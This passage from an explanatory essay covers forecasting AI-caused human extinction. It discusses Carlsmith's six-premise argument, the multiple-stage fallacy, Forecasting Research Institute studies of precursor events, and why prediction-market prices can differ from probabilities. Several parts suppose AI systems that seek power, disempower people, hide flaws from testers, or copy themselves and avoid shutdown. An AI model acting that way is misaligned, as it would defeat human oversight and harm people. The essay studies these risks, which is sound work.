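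| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but didn't publish new figures for the steps.

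His 5% is the probability of a different event from E, so P(E) could be lower or higher. It could be lower because an existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive, and higher because E could happen between 2070 and 2100 or result from people misusing AI that never sought power.

#### Which steps matter

Doubling any factor in a product doubles the total, so a step matters most when plausible estimates of it differ by a large ratio. The sixth step hardly matters, because its probability can't rise by more than a twentieth, and the first step's can't rise by much more than half.

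| Change to the published figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Step 1 is certain | 7.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 are certain | 9.9% |
| Steps 3, 4 and 5 are each 20% | 0.4% |
| Steps 3, 4 and 5 are each 70% | 17% |

Only the first step closely resembles anything that markets price. It is similar to the arrival of AGI, though it can happen without an announcement. Certainty that these systems will arrive in time would raise the overall probability only from about 5% to 8%, while the middle three steps can change it more than fortyfold.

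Those three steps depend on questions that no contract settles. Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% because he was unsure how hard it would be to make a system behave safely in the situations it would meet. He expected testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless the system deliberately hid them. On the fifth step, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might well contain a disaster of that size before they lost control everywhere.

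The fourth step looks easier to turn into a contract because it includes a sum of money. A Manifold question with the same $1 trillion threshold and 2070 deadline stood at 44% in early 2025, more than three times the 14% that Carlsmith's first four steps imply. But under that question's criteria, a million deaths could substitute for the damage, and an AI did not have to seek power. It would resolve to Yes after many disasters unrelated to his argument.

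He did not think his premises were precise enough for prediction markets, and he called the numbers unstable. His low and high estimates for the steps gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

#### If the six numbers were prices

Suppose the same six numbers were the marginal prices of six contracts on an exchange. Multiplying them would still give 5%, but the calculation would no longer be justified. The probability that all six events happen could be anything from 0 to 40%. The upper Fréchet bound is the lowest price. The lower bound is positive only if the six prices add up to more than 5, and these add up to 3.85, so it is zero.

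The actual contracts would have very different prices. If each one paid only when its step and all the earlier steps had happened, the prices would be those in the last column of the premises table, falling from 65 cents to about 5. The last price alone would give the probability of the whole chain. Multiplying all six prices would give about one in 38,000, because it would count the doubt about the first step six times, the doubt about the second step five times, and so on.

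### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not make estimates in this way at all. In what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a small number. He says this can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky points out that a 74% chance requires something like 90% for one stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance.

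He gives three reasons why such estimates tend to be too low:

- people do not revise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened
- they overlook other routes to the same outcome
- they prefer moderate probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total

#### Why later links should rise

The first problem arises when several steps depend on the same thing we don't know. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Once we know which is true, the failures are independent.

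| Safeguard | Chance of failure on its own | Chance of failure if the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
| **Product** | **12.5%** | **36.5%** |

Each of the three safeguards initially has a 50% chance of failing. But if the first one fails, AI is probably hard to control, so the second will probably fail too. A forecaster who keeps all three at 50% and multiplies them gets 12.5%, about a third of the correct probability that all three fail. With six safeguards, she would get 1.6% instead of 27%.

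Carlsmith knew about this problem and said that the earlier premises raised his estimate for the fourth step "a lot". It is hard to know whether 65% is high enough. If unsafe systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, institutions may be weak and AI may be improving quickly, and both would make the fifth step more likely. But the damage could also frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth step less likely, so conditioning on earlier steps does not always raise the probability of later ones.

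The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. By March 2016, traders knew that Trump had passed four stages, and also which states he had won and by how much. Silver's 25% had to cover all the ways Trump might have got that far, including narrow victories that would have left him in a poor position. A price of 74% after a strong run does not prove that 25% was wrong beforehand. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast might have been reasonable, but objects to how Silver reached it.

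#### In defence of stages

The chain rule is a theorem, so the fallacy must lie in the probabilities people multiply. Kaufman made this argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive someone whose body was frozen after death.

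Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going well, and that he had left out other routes because he considered them far less likely than the main one. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up. He admitted to one mistake of the kind Yudkowsky described. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he reduced this in a later version.

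He also argued that the method works well in ordinary use. Businesses often predict how many visitors to a website will become customers by estimating how many will get through each step, and he said this is much more accurate than guessing the final figure. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page in which someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time. These examples are useful, but nobody can correct an estimate of the last step to extinction the way a business corrects its estimates, by counting how many people complete each step.

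Another commenter explained why even careful conditioning may miss some adjustments. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would also improve the odds of revival. Someone adjusting about 30 probabilities for every such possibility could easily miss some. Kaufman agreed that this is a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously.

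#### Fewer stages, or the opposite question

One way to test for the fallacy is to repeat the estimate with a different number of steps. A forecaster who gave every step 50% would get 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, almost the same as before.

The two versions are slightly incoherent. The shorter one drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every case in the longer one and some others, and its total should be at least as high. It is half a point lower, but that is too small to matter, and Carlsmith said that small differences were noise. Comparing his two totals is not very informative anyway, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent. A more pessimistic reviewer who tried both versions got 77% with three steps and 69% with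 six.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, giving the chance that each premise would turn out false. This may help readers who feel that a low number is always the cautious answer, but the same bias remains. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six premises fails, so moderate answers push up the estimated chance of survival.

Listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive would push the estimate the other way. If survival required six achievements and each had a 50% chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 98%. The choice of which outcome gets the long list can therefore influence the answer. But some outcomes do require many things to happen, and as Carlsmith pointed out, using very few premises can hide this.

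A direct estimate is a better check if the forecaster makes it separately. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, later worked through the same six premises. Their median answers to the first four multiply to about 10%. They gave 5% to the fifth and 40% to the sixth, which reduces the product to 0.2%. Their direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product.

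Yudkowsky would expect the two methods to differ in this direction. The gap doesn't prove that the step estimates were too low, because the product of the medians for each step can differ from the median direct estimate even when every forecaster is consistent. The direct estimate could also have been too high, since people find it hard to distinguish 0.2% from 1%. A forecaster who finds such a gap in her own answers has to change some of them, and she can use the chain to see which links to reconsider.

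## Experiments on which precursors move extinction forecasts

No market measures how much a precursor changes the probability of extinction, but researchers can ask people to estimate this. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely extinction is, which earlier events would change their estimates, and by how much. Their answers are opinions, but they show which contracts would matter to people with different views of the risk.

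### Extinction forecasts with and without AGI

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave E a 0.38% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The table gives the median answers of the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who responded.

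| Group | E before 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The assumption appears to raise the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold and the experts' threefold, but the conditional question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gives the tournament's forecasts for extinction by 2100 from any source as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields, which exactly match the figures in the table. People who read the conditional question literally may therefore have thought that AGI makes no difference to the risk, though the rise is real if they took the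 question to mean extinction caused by AI.

Even then, the bound on how far a milestone can raise a forecast allows a rise from 0.225% to 1% only if the forecaster gives AGI by 2070 a 22.5% chance or less.

### Value of information

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the precursors most informative about E. They ranked them by *value of information*, the amount of uncertainty about E that a forecaster expects to lose by learning whether a precursor M happened. This measure accounts for both how much a precursor would change a forecast and how likely it is to happen.

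The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its *entropy*. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. If p is the current forecast of E, and m, x and y have the same meanings as before, then:

value of information = H(p) − [m·H(x) + (1 − m)·H(y)]

The term in square brackets is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster knows whether M happened. McCaslin and colleagues express the same quantity using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

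The value of information can't exceed H(p), which is what the forecaster would gain by learning whether E itself happens. Dividing the value of information by H(p) gives the *percentage of maximum*, which allows a fair comparison between people with very different forecasts of E.

One superforecaster in the study gave E a 0.1% chance. The forecaster gave only a 0.5% chance to "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems cut off many people's savings, movement, internet access or votes. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the forecast of E to 10%. The chance of disempowerment followed by E is therefore 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the total risk. The other half comes from the case without disempowerment, so y is also about 0.05%.

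| Does the precursor happen? | Chance | Forecast of E | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4690 bits |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0062 bits |
| **Average** | | **0.1%** | **0.0085 bits** |

The forecaster's initial uncertainty was 0.0114 bits. Learning whether the precursor occurred would reduce it by 0.0029 bits on average, or 25% of the maximum possible. The forecaster would usually learn almost nothing, but would learn a lot in the rare case that the precursor occurred.

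A milestone with even odds cannot score nearly as high for this person. The maximum is 9%, for a milestone that E requires. Such a milestone would raise the forecast to 0.2% if it happened and lower it to zero if it didn't. A milestone that would raise the forecast to 0.115% or lower it to 0.085% scores 0.14%.

### Which precursors scored highest

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to forecast E, then to name events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change that forecast, usually by raising it. The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules.

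Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist. They spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question and also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold for comparison. Eleven experts worried about AI each rated a random selection from the shortlist. The superforecasters' average forecast of E was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%.

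| Precursor and deadline | Chance, according to superforecasters | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk (2050) | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
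| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible (2030) | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, with alignment difficult and neglected by politicians (2070) | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that passes tests of alignment (2070) | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (2040) | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |
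| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself (2030) | 35% | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The scores are averages of the percentage of maximum. The question about AI matching human intelligence was Metaculus's most popular AI question with a deadline after 2030. Superforecasters thought AI was slightly more likely than not to reach this milestone, but the question's average score was only 0.14%. On average, they would not have raised their forecast of E at all if AI reached it, even though a contract on the milestone could go from 53 cents to a dollar.

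None of the ten popular questions scored above 0.28%, and those about AI making films and playing chess scored 0.00%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average than the popular ones. Only 7% of the topic labels that the researchers gave to platform questions concerned harm caused by AI, compared with 20% for the interview questions.

Experts, by contrast, gave the intelligence milestone a score of 4.19%, their third-highest out of 13, probably because they already thought that very capable AI could kill everyone. Contracts on AGI are therefore more useful to people who already fear AGI than to people who are undecided about the danger.

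The same news could move the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. If nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, the experts' forecasts of E would rise by about half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

#### How firm the ranking is

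The order of the list is much less certain than the decimals suggest. One answer, from the person in the worked example, accounts for most of the 3.55% for administrative disempowerment. The other seven answers average about 0.5%. On average, those seven people would not have changed their forecast of E if the event happened.

The top score also depends on one strong opinion. On average, superforecasters said they would multiply their forecast of E by 23 if a disaster killed a million people and the response was ineffective. But a coherent forecaster who gives a precursor a 6% chance can multiply her forecast by at most 17 if it happens, so the average must include someone who gave the disaster a chance well below 6%.

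Only four to six experts rated each question. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions in either group had significantly different average scores. The ninefold advantage of the interview questions was significant (p = 0.025), but a similar advantage among questions with later deadlines was not.

The shortlist may also have missed good questions. To choose it, the researchers asked colleagues who knew the experts' views to stand in for them, but these colleagues predicted the experts' views poorly. The researchers picked the question about AI buying goods by itself at random from the bottom half of the list, yet experts gave it their second-highest score among questions with a 2030 deadline.

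Many participants found conditional forecasting hard. Their first answers often implied that E and the precursor together were more likely than E alone, which is impossible, and the researchers had to ask them to revise. Since even experienced forecasters made these mistakes, the thinly traded conditional prices on Manifold probably contain similar ones.

### Disasters that might make people safer

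The experts' forecasts imply that extinction is more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 than if it doesn't. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study found this surprising, because such an event would be a sign that AI is dangerous but could also frighten governments into acting, which might reduce the risk overall.

The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that the experts might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It added that in another of its studies, a similar group of worried experts would instead lower their forecasts, mostly for the reason the commenter gave, if an incident killed many people or caused great damage.

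This may explain why the top-scoring precursor includes a failed response. A contract on a million deaths alone would pay out whether the disaster led to strict controls or nothing changed, so a rise in its price might reasonably make some worried experts less worried. Manifold's conditional prices for E also depend heavily on whether the response is sufficient.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered four precursors together: administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a power-seeking AI, and mass deaths with an ineffective response. They gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations of yes and no answers, and a forecast of E for each combination. Joint contracts on the four events would give only the probabilities of the combinations, so these forecasts supply the missing probabilities of E given each one.

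| Combination | Change in forecast of E | Forecast of E |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four happens | 0.3 times | about 0.3% |
| All 16 combinations, weighted by probability | | 0.94% |
| All four happen | 10.7 times | about 10% |

Even with the worst combination, their average forecast of E was only about 10%, lower than the experts' forecast before any of these events had happened.

The overall 0.94% is much higher than the main survey's 0.25%. Two people had raised their forecasts since then, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, but this could have raised the average only to about 0.8%. The rest of the difference probably arose because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the forecasts of E. A total calculated from two sets of averages need not equal the average of people's own totals.

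### Agreement on AI, disagreement on catastrophe

If people disagreed about extinction mainly because they expected different precursors, market prices could bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute reports that it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. *Risk Analysis* published the study as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

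The participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or an annual world economy of less than $1 trillion. This definition is closer to E than Carlsmith's is, because it excludes a world where AI holds power permanently but billions of people live in prosperity.

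| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Serious harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

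The two groups' final median forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170, but their forecasts of powerful AI differ by only two percentage points. By the law of total probability, someone with the sceptics' medians can give catastrophe at most a 0.13% chance if powerful AI arrives, while someone with the worried group's medians must give it at least 9%, even if they think catastrophe is certain without powerful AI. A market price for powerful AI would therefore do almost nothing to settle the disagreement.

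A suitable precursor could, in principle, settle the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics. Suppose both groups agreed that some event would make catastrophe 40% likely and that catastrophe could not happen without it. If the worried group gave the event a 50% chance and the sceptics gave it 0.3%, their forecasts of catastrophe would be 20% and 0.12%. Their forecasts would match once they knew whether the event had happened.

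The participants found no precursor resolving by 2030 that would come close to settling their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

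Karger explains in the interview why it would have so little effect. Sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If the finding came, they would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's 20%. If it didn't, the worried group would become less worried, but not nearly enough to agree with the sceptics.

The groups also disagreed little about progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects. This matches the low score for the intelligence milestone in *Conditional Trees*, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies.

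Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over 1,000 years, the two groups gave similar chances of the "serious harm" in the table, which includes extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, while the worried group put most of it before 2100. The deadline in E therefore makes the groups look further apart than a longer one would, although their agreement over 1,000 years comes partly from counting harms less severe than extinction.

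The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Few contracts that settle by 2030 are relevant to that difference.

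One question both groups found highly informative was whether people they trusted would change their minds about the risk. A market on this question could be settled with a survey. But the price would forecast opinion, and traders who used it to revise their own views could be following each other.

### Does accuracy on precursors carry over to extinction?

If people who forecast precursors well also tended to agree about extinction, we would have a reason to prefer their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is a first test, based on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

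Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

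This does not necessarily discredit the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and forecasts of any long-term risk.

The result is weak evidence that no such relation exists. Many questions were about climate technology, weapons or other subjects, so a person's overall score is a poor measure of their understanding of AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions do little to distinguish good forecasters from cautious ones.

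Correcting the error about AI progress would not by itself raise a sceptic's forecast of catastrophe much. Someone who gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 0.12% chance would raise her forecast of catastrophe to at most 0.13% if she became certain that powerful AI would arrive. It would rise further only if she also came to think catastrophe more likely given powerful AI, for example because an earlier arrival leaves more time for things to go wrong before 2100.

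*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel the institute has since set up to forecast AI progress repeatedly. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had developed in line with a "rapid" scenario. The institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but reworded it after a critic pointed out that it was a forecast of the panel's opinion.

Many of the precursors in these studies will resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people for new forecasts of E then and comparing them with the conditional forecasts they gave in 2023. For example, a forecaster might have said that administrative disempowerment would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 10%. If it happened and she moved only to 0.2%, we would know that her conditional forecast had poorly predicted her own later opinion, but not how likely extinction had become.

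## When a price is not the probability of the event

The bounds so far assume that a contract's price equals the probability of its event. If M is necessary for E and a contract on M costs 20 cents, these bounds put P(E) at no more than 20%. But the price also depends on what traders expect the payout to be worth, how long they must wait for it and how much they disagree. Any of these can make the correct upper bound higher than 20%, and the risk of extinction can mean that the price gives no upper bound at all.

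### Extinction before settlement

The payment problem that makes contracts on extinction useless also distorts the price of any contract that could still be open when extinction happens.

Let M be a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, which E requires. Suppose an exchange pays Yes holders as soon as official figures confirm the fall. If AI killed nearly everyone within a week, M would have happened, but nobody would collect. Suppose also that every trader has these beliefs:

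| Outcome | Probability | Yes pays | No pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before the contract settles | 30% | nothing | nothing |
| M happens and the contract settles | 14% | $1 | $0 |
| M never happens | 56% | $0 | $1 |

A trader can spend her winnings only if the contract settles, which has a 70% chance of happening. Yes pays in a fifth of those cases (14/70), so she values it at 20 cents. The price q is therefore the probability of M given no extinction before settlement.

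The full probability of M is higher, because M also happens in every case of extinction. If e is the probability of extinction before settlement, then:

P(M) = q(1 − e) + e

With q = 0.2 and e = 0.3, this gives P(M) = 0.14 + 0.3 = 0.44. P(E) still can't exceed P(M), but the 20-cent price is below both P(M) and e, so it doesn't put a cap on e. To correct the price we would need to know e, which is a large part of what we were trying to find out, and a price of 20 cents is compatible with any e below 100%.

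The cap does apply to slower disasters. Suppose an engineered pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, the exchange pays out, and the rest die over the next decade. Later extinction still requires M, so if people survive until the contract settles, the chance of later extinction is at most the chance of M given settlement, which is q, or 20%. Slow extinction can therefore add at most 0.7 × 20% = 14 percentage points to the 30% for fast extinction, giving the same maximum of 44%.

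The size of the error depends on e:

| Chance of extinction before settlement | P(M) when the contract costs 20 cents |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 1% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 44% |

If M is not necessary for extinction, it may or may not happen in the cases where everyone dies, so P(M) can be anywhere from q(1 − e) to q(1 − e) + e. When q is 20% and e is 1%, that range is 19.8% to 20.8%. Anyone who thinks extinction within the next year is very unlikely can therefore ignore this problem for contracts that settle within a year. But the bounds depend most on long-running contracts, where the distortion is greatest. A contract that caps the probability of extinction before 2100, for example, has to stay open until 2100, because an earlier deadline would miss later disasters.

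The same correction applies to forecasts that can be scored only if someone survives. Metaculus users put the chance of a 10% fall in population at 35%. If they ignored the cases in which nobody is left, the cap on P(E) rises to 36% for someone who puts e at 2%, and to 48% for someone who puts e at 20%.

### What a dollar is worth in each outcome

A payout is worth nothing after extinction, but its value can also vary among outcomes that people survive. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because money is worth more to them after a fire. For the same reason, a contract on a disaster can cost more than the disaster's probability. A contract on AGI can cost less than its probability if traders expect AGI to make them so rich that an extra dollar would hardly matter.

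Let p be the probability that traders give M, and let k be the value of a dollar if M happens divided by its value if M doesn't. Then:

q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p)

Suppose traders give M a 20% chance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after M, they will pay 33 cents for the contract. If it would be worth half as much, they will pay 11 cents. We can also start from a price of 20 cents and calculate the belief behind it:

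| Value of a dollar if M happens, compared with its value if not | Probability traders give M |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A tenth as much | 71% |

For most contracts k is close to 1, because the event has little effect on the rest of a trader's life and she bets only a small part of her savings. Assuming this is reasonable for a contract about which company will have the top-ranked model next month, but much less reasonable for one about AGI or a disaster that kills a billion people.

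The Fréchet bounds and the linear program still apply, but to *pricing weights* instead of probabilities, because weights add up in the same way. An outcome's pricing weight is its probability multiplied by the value of a dollar in that outcome, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. If we ignore delay, a contract's price is the total weight of the outcomes in which it pays. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some set of weights fits any coherent prices, but those weights need not match anyone's beliefs.

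This makes the cap on extinction true but useless. The pricing weight of E can't exceed that of M, but the weight of E is its probability multiplied by the value of money after extinction, which is zero. The weight is therefore zero whether a trader thinks extinction is nearly certain or impossible. To infer beliefs from weights, we need to know what money is worth in each outcome, and the prices don't contain that information.

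### Money tied up for years

Lost interest can also keep a price away from the probability. Suppose savings earn 4% a year and an exchange pays no interest on the money that traders stake. A dollar that arrives in ten years is then worth 68 cents today. A trader who gives M a 20% chance values Yes at 0.2 × 68 = 14 cents and No at 0.8 × 68 = 54 cents. She will buy Yes only if it costs less than 14 cents, and No only if it costs less than 54 cents, which is when Yes costs more than 46 cents. If the price of Yes is between 14 and 46 cents, she does better to keep her money in savings. Even if everyone agreed that M had a 20% chance, no new trader would have a reason to correct a price of 40 cents.

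| Years until settlement | Prices of Yes that a shared belief of 20% would leave uncorrected | Highest shared belief that fits a price of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 23 cents | 21% |
| 4 | 17 to 32 cents | 23% |
| 10 | 14 to 46 cents | 30% |
| 24 (about 2050) | 8 to 69 cents | 51% |
| 73 (about 2100) | 1 to 95 cents | no limit |

If M is necessary for E, the cap on the probability of E is the figure in the last column rather than 20%. Under these assumptions, a contract that settles in 2100 gives no cap. An exchange could solve this by paying the market rate of interest on stakes.

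Polymarket's records show how much waiting discourages traders. Some of its markets have several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, such as an election between candidates A, B and C. A bet against A and a bet against B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a bet on C. Polymarket lets traders swap the first pair for the second at any time, but not the second for the first. If bets on all three candidates cost 97 cents in total, a trader who buys them is certain to make 3 cents, but she has to wait for the result.

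In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) examined 259 million trades, on events listed up to the end of 2025, to find traders who had exploited such mispricings. They estimate that traders made $1.086 million with the instant swap and only $32,000 by holding complete sets of bets until settlement. In separate data from April and May 2026, most of the mispricings they found were ones that traders could exploit only by waiting. The study did not test the effect of adding the missing swap to Polymarket, so other differences between the two kinds of trade may explain part of the gap in profits. But if traders won't wait for an election to end, they are unlikely to correct the price of a contract that settles in 2100.

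### Traders who disagree

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) proved that when traders disagree about an event's probability, the price need not equal their average belief. In the simplest version of the paper's model, all traders have the same amount to bet, and each bets all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced.

Suppose Yes costs π dollars, and let s be the share of traders who think M is more likely than π. If each trader has one dollar, these optimists buy 1/π Yes contracts each, and the others buy 1/(1 − π) No contracts each. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so:

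s / π = (1 − s) / (1 − π)

The only solution is s = π. At a price of 20 cents, 20% of traders think the probability of M is above 20%, and 80% think it is below that.

Their average belief could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to about 36%. It is lowest if the optimists are barely above 20% and everyone else is at zero (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). It is highest if the optimists are certain of M and everyone else is barely below 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%). In general, for a price π, the average lies between π² and 2π − π², and the price is exactly in the middle of that range.

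| Price of Yes | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 20 cents | 4% | 36% |
| 44 cents | 19% | 69% |
| 70 cents | 49% | 91% |

The last row comes from Marginal Revolution's *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), where a contract on George W. Bush winning that year's presidential election cost 70 cents. The 44 cents is the Kalshi price of a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030.

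If M is necessary for E, every coherent trader gives E at most the probability she gives M, so the traders' average probability for E is at most their average for M. If a contract on M trades at 20 cents, the upper bound on their average P(E) is therefore 36%, not 20%. Manski found that his results still hold if traders revise their beliefs in plausible ways after seeing the price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that prices are usually close to the average belief. Their argument depends on how much each trader bets. Suppose half the traders give M a 10% chance and the other half give it 50%, so the average is 30%. If every trader bets all their money, as in Manski's model, the price is 50 cents, because at any lower price above 10 cents the optimists would want to buy more Yes contracts than the pessimists had the money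 to bet against.

Most people are more cautious than this. Suppose the traders are equally wealthy and value each doubling of their wealth equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. If Yes costs 30 cents, the optimists stake about 29% of their money on it and the pessimists stake about 67% of theirs on No. Both groups then want the same number of contracts, so the price settles at 30 cents, which is exactly the average belief. With other attitudes to risk, the price does not exactly match the average belief, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap is small at standard levels of risk aversion. The gap grows as beliefs spread out.

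This is a good reply for ordinary contracts, since few people bet everything they have on one event. It is weaker for contracts on AI disasters, where beliefs are unusually spread out. Even a price that matches traders' average belief may be far from what anyone else believes. Several of Manifold's questions about AI disasters have fewer than ten traders, so one person with a lot of mana can move the price a lot.

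### Buying and selling prices as limits

The linear program can handle uncertainty about prices if we replace each exact price with a lower and an upper limit. For a contract that traders can sell for 58 cents and buy for 62, the constraint becomes:

0.58 ≤ P(M) ≤ 0.62

The highest possible value of P(E) is then the cost of the cheapest hedge when the trader buys contracts at the ask price and sells them at the bid price. The gaps between the two prices add up when a hedge combines several contracts.

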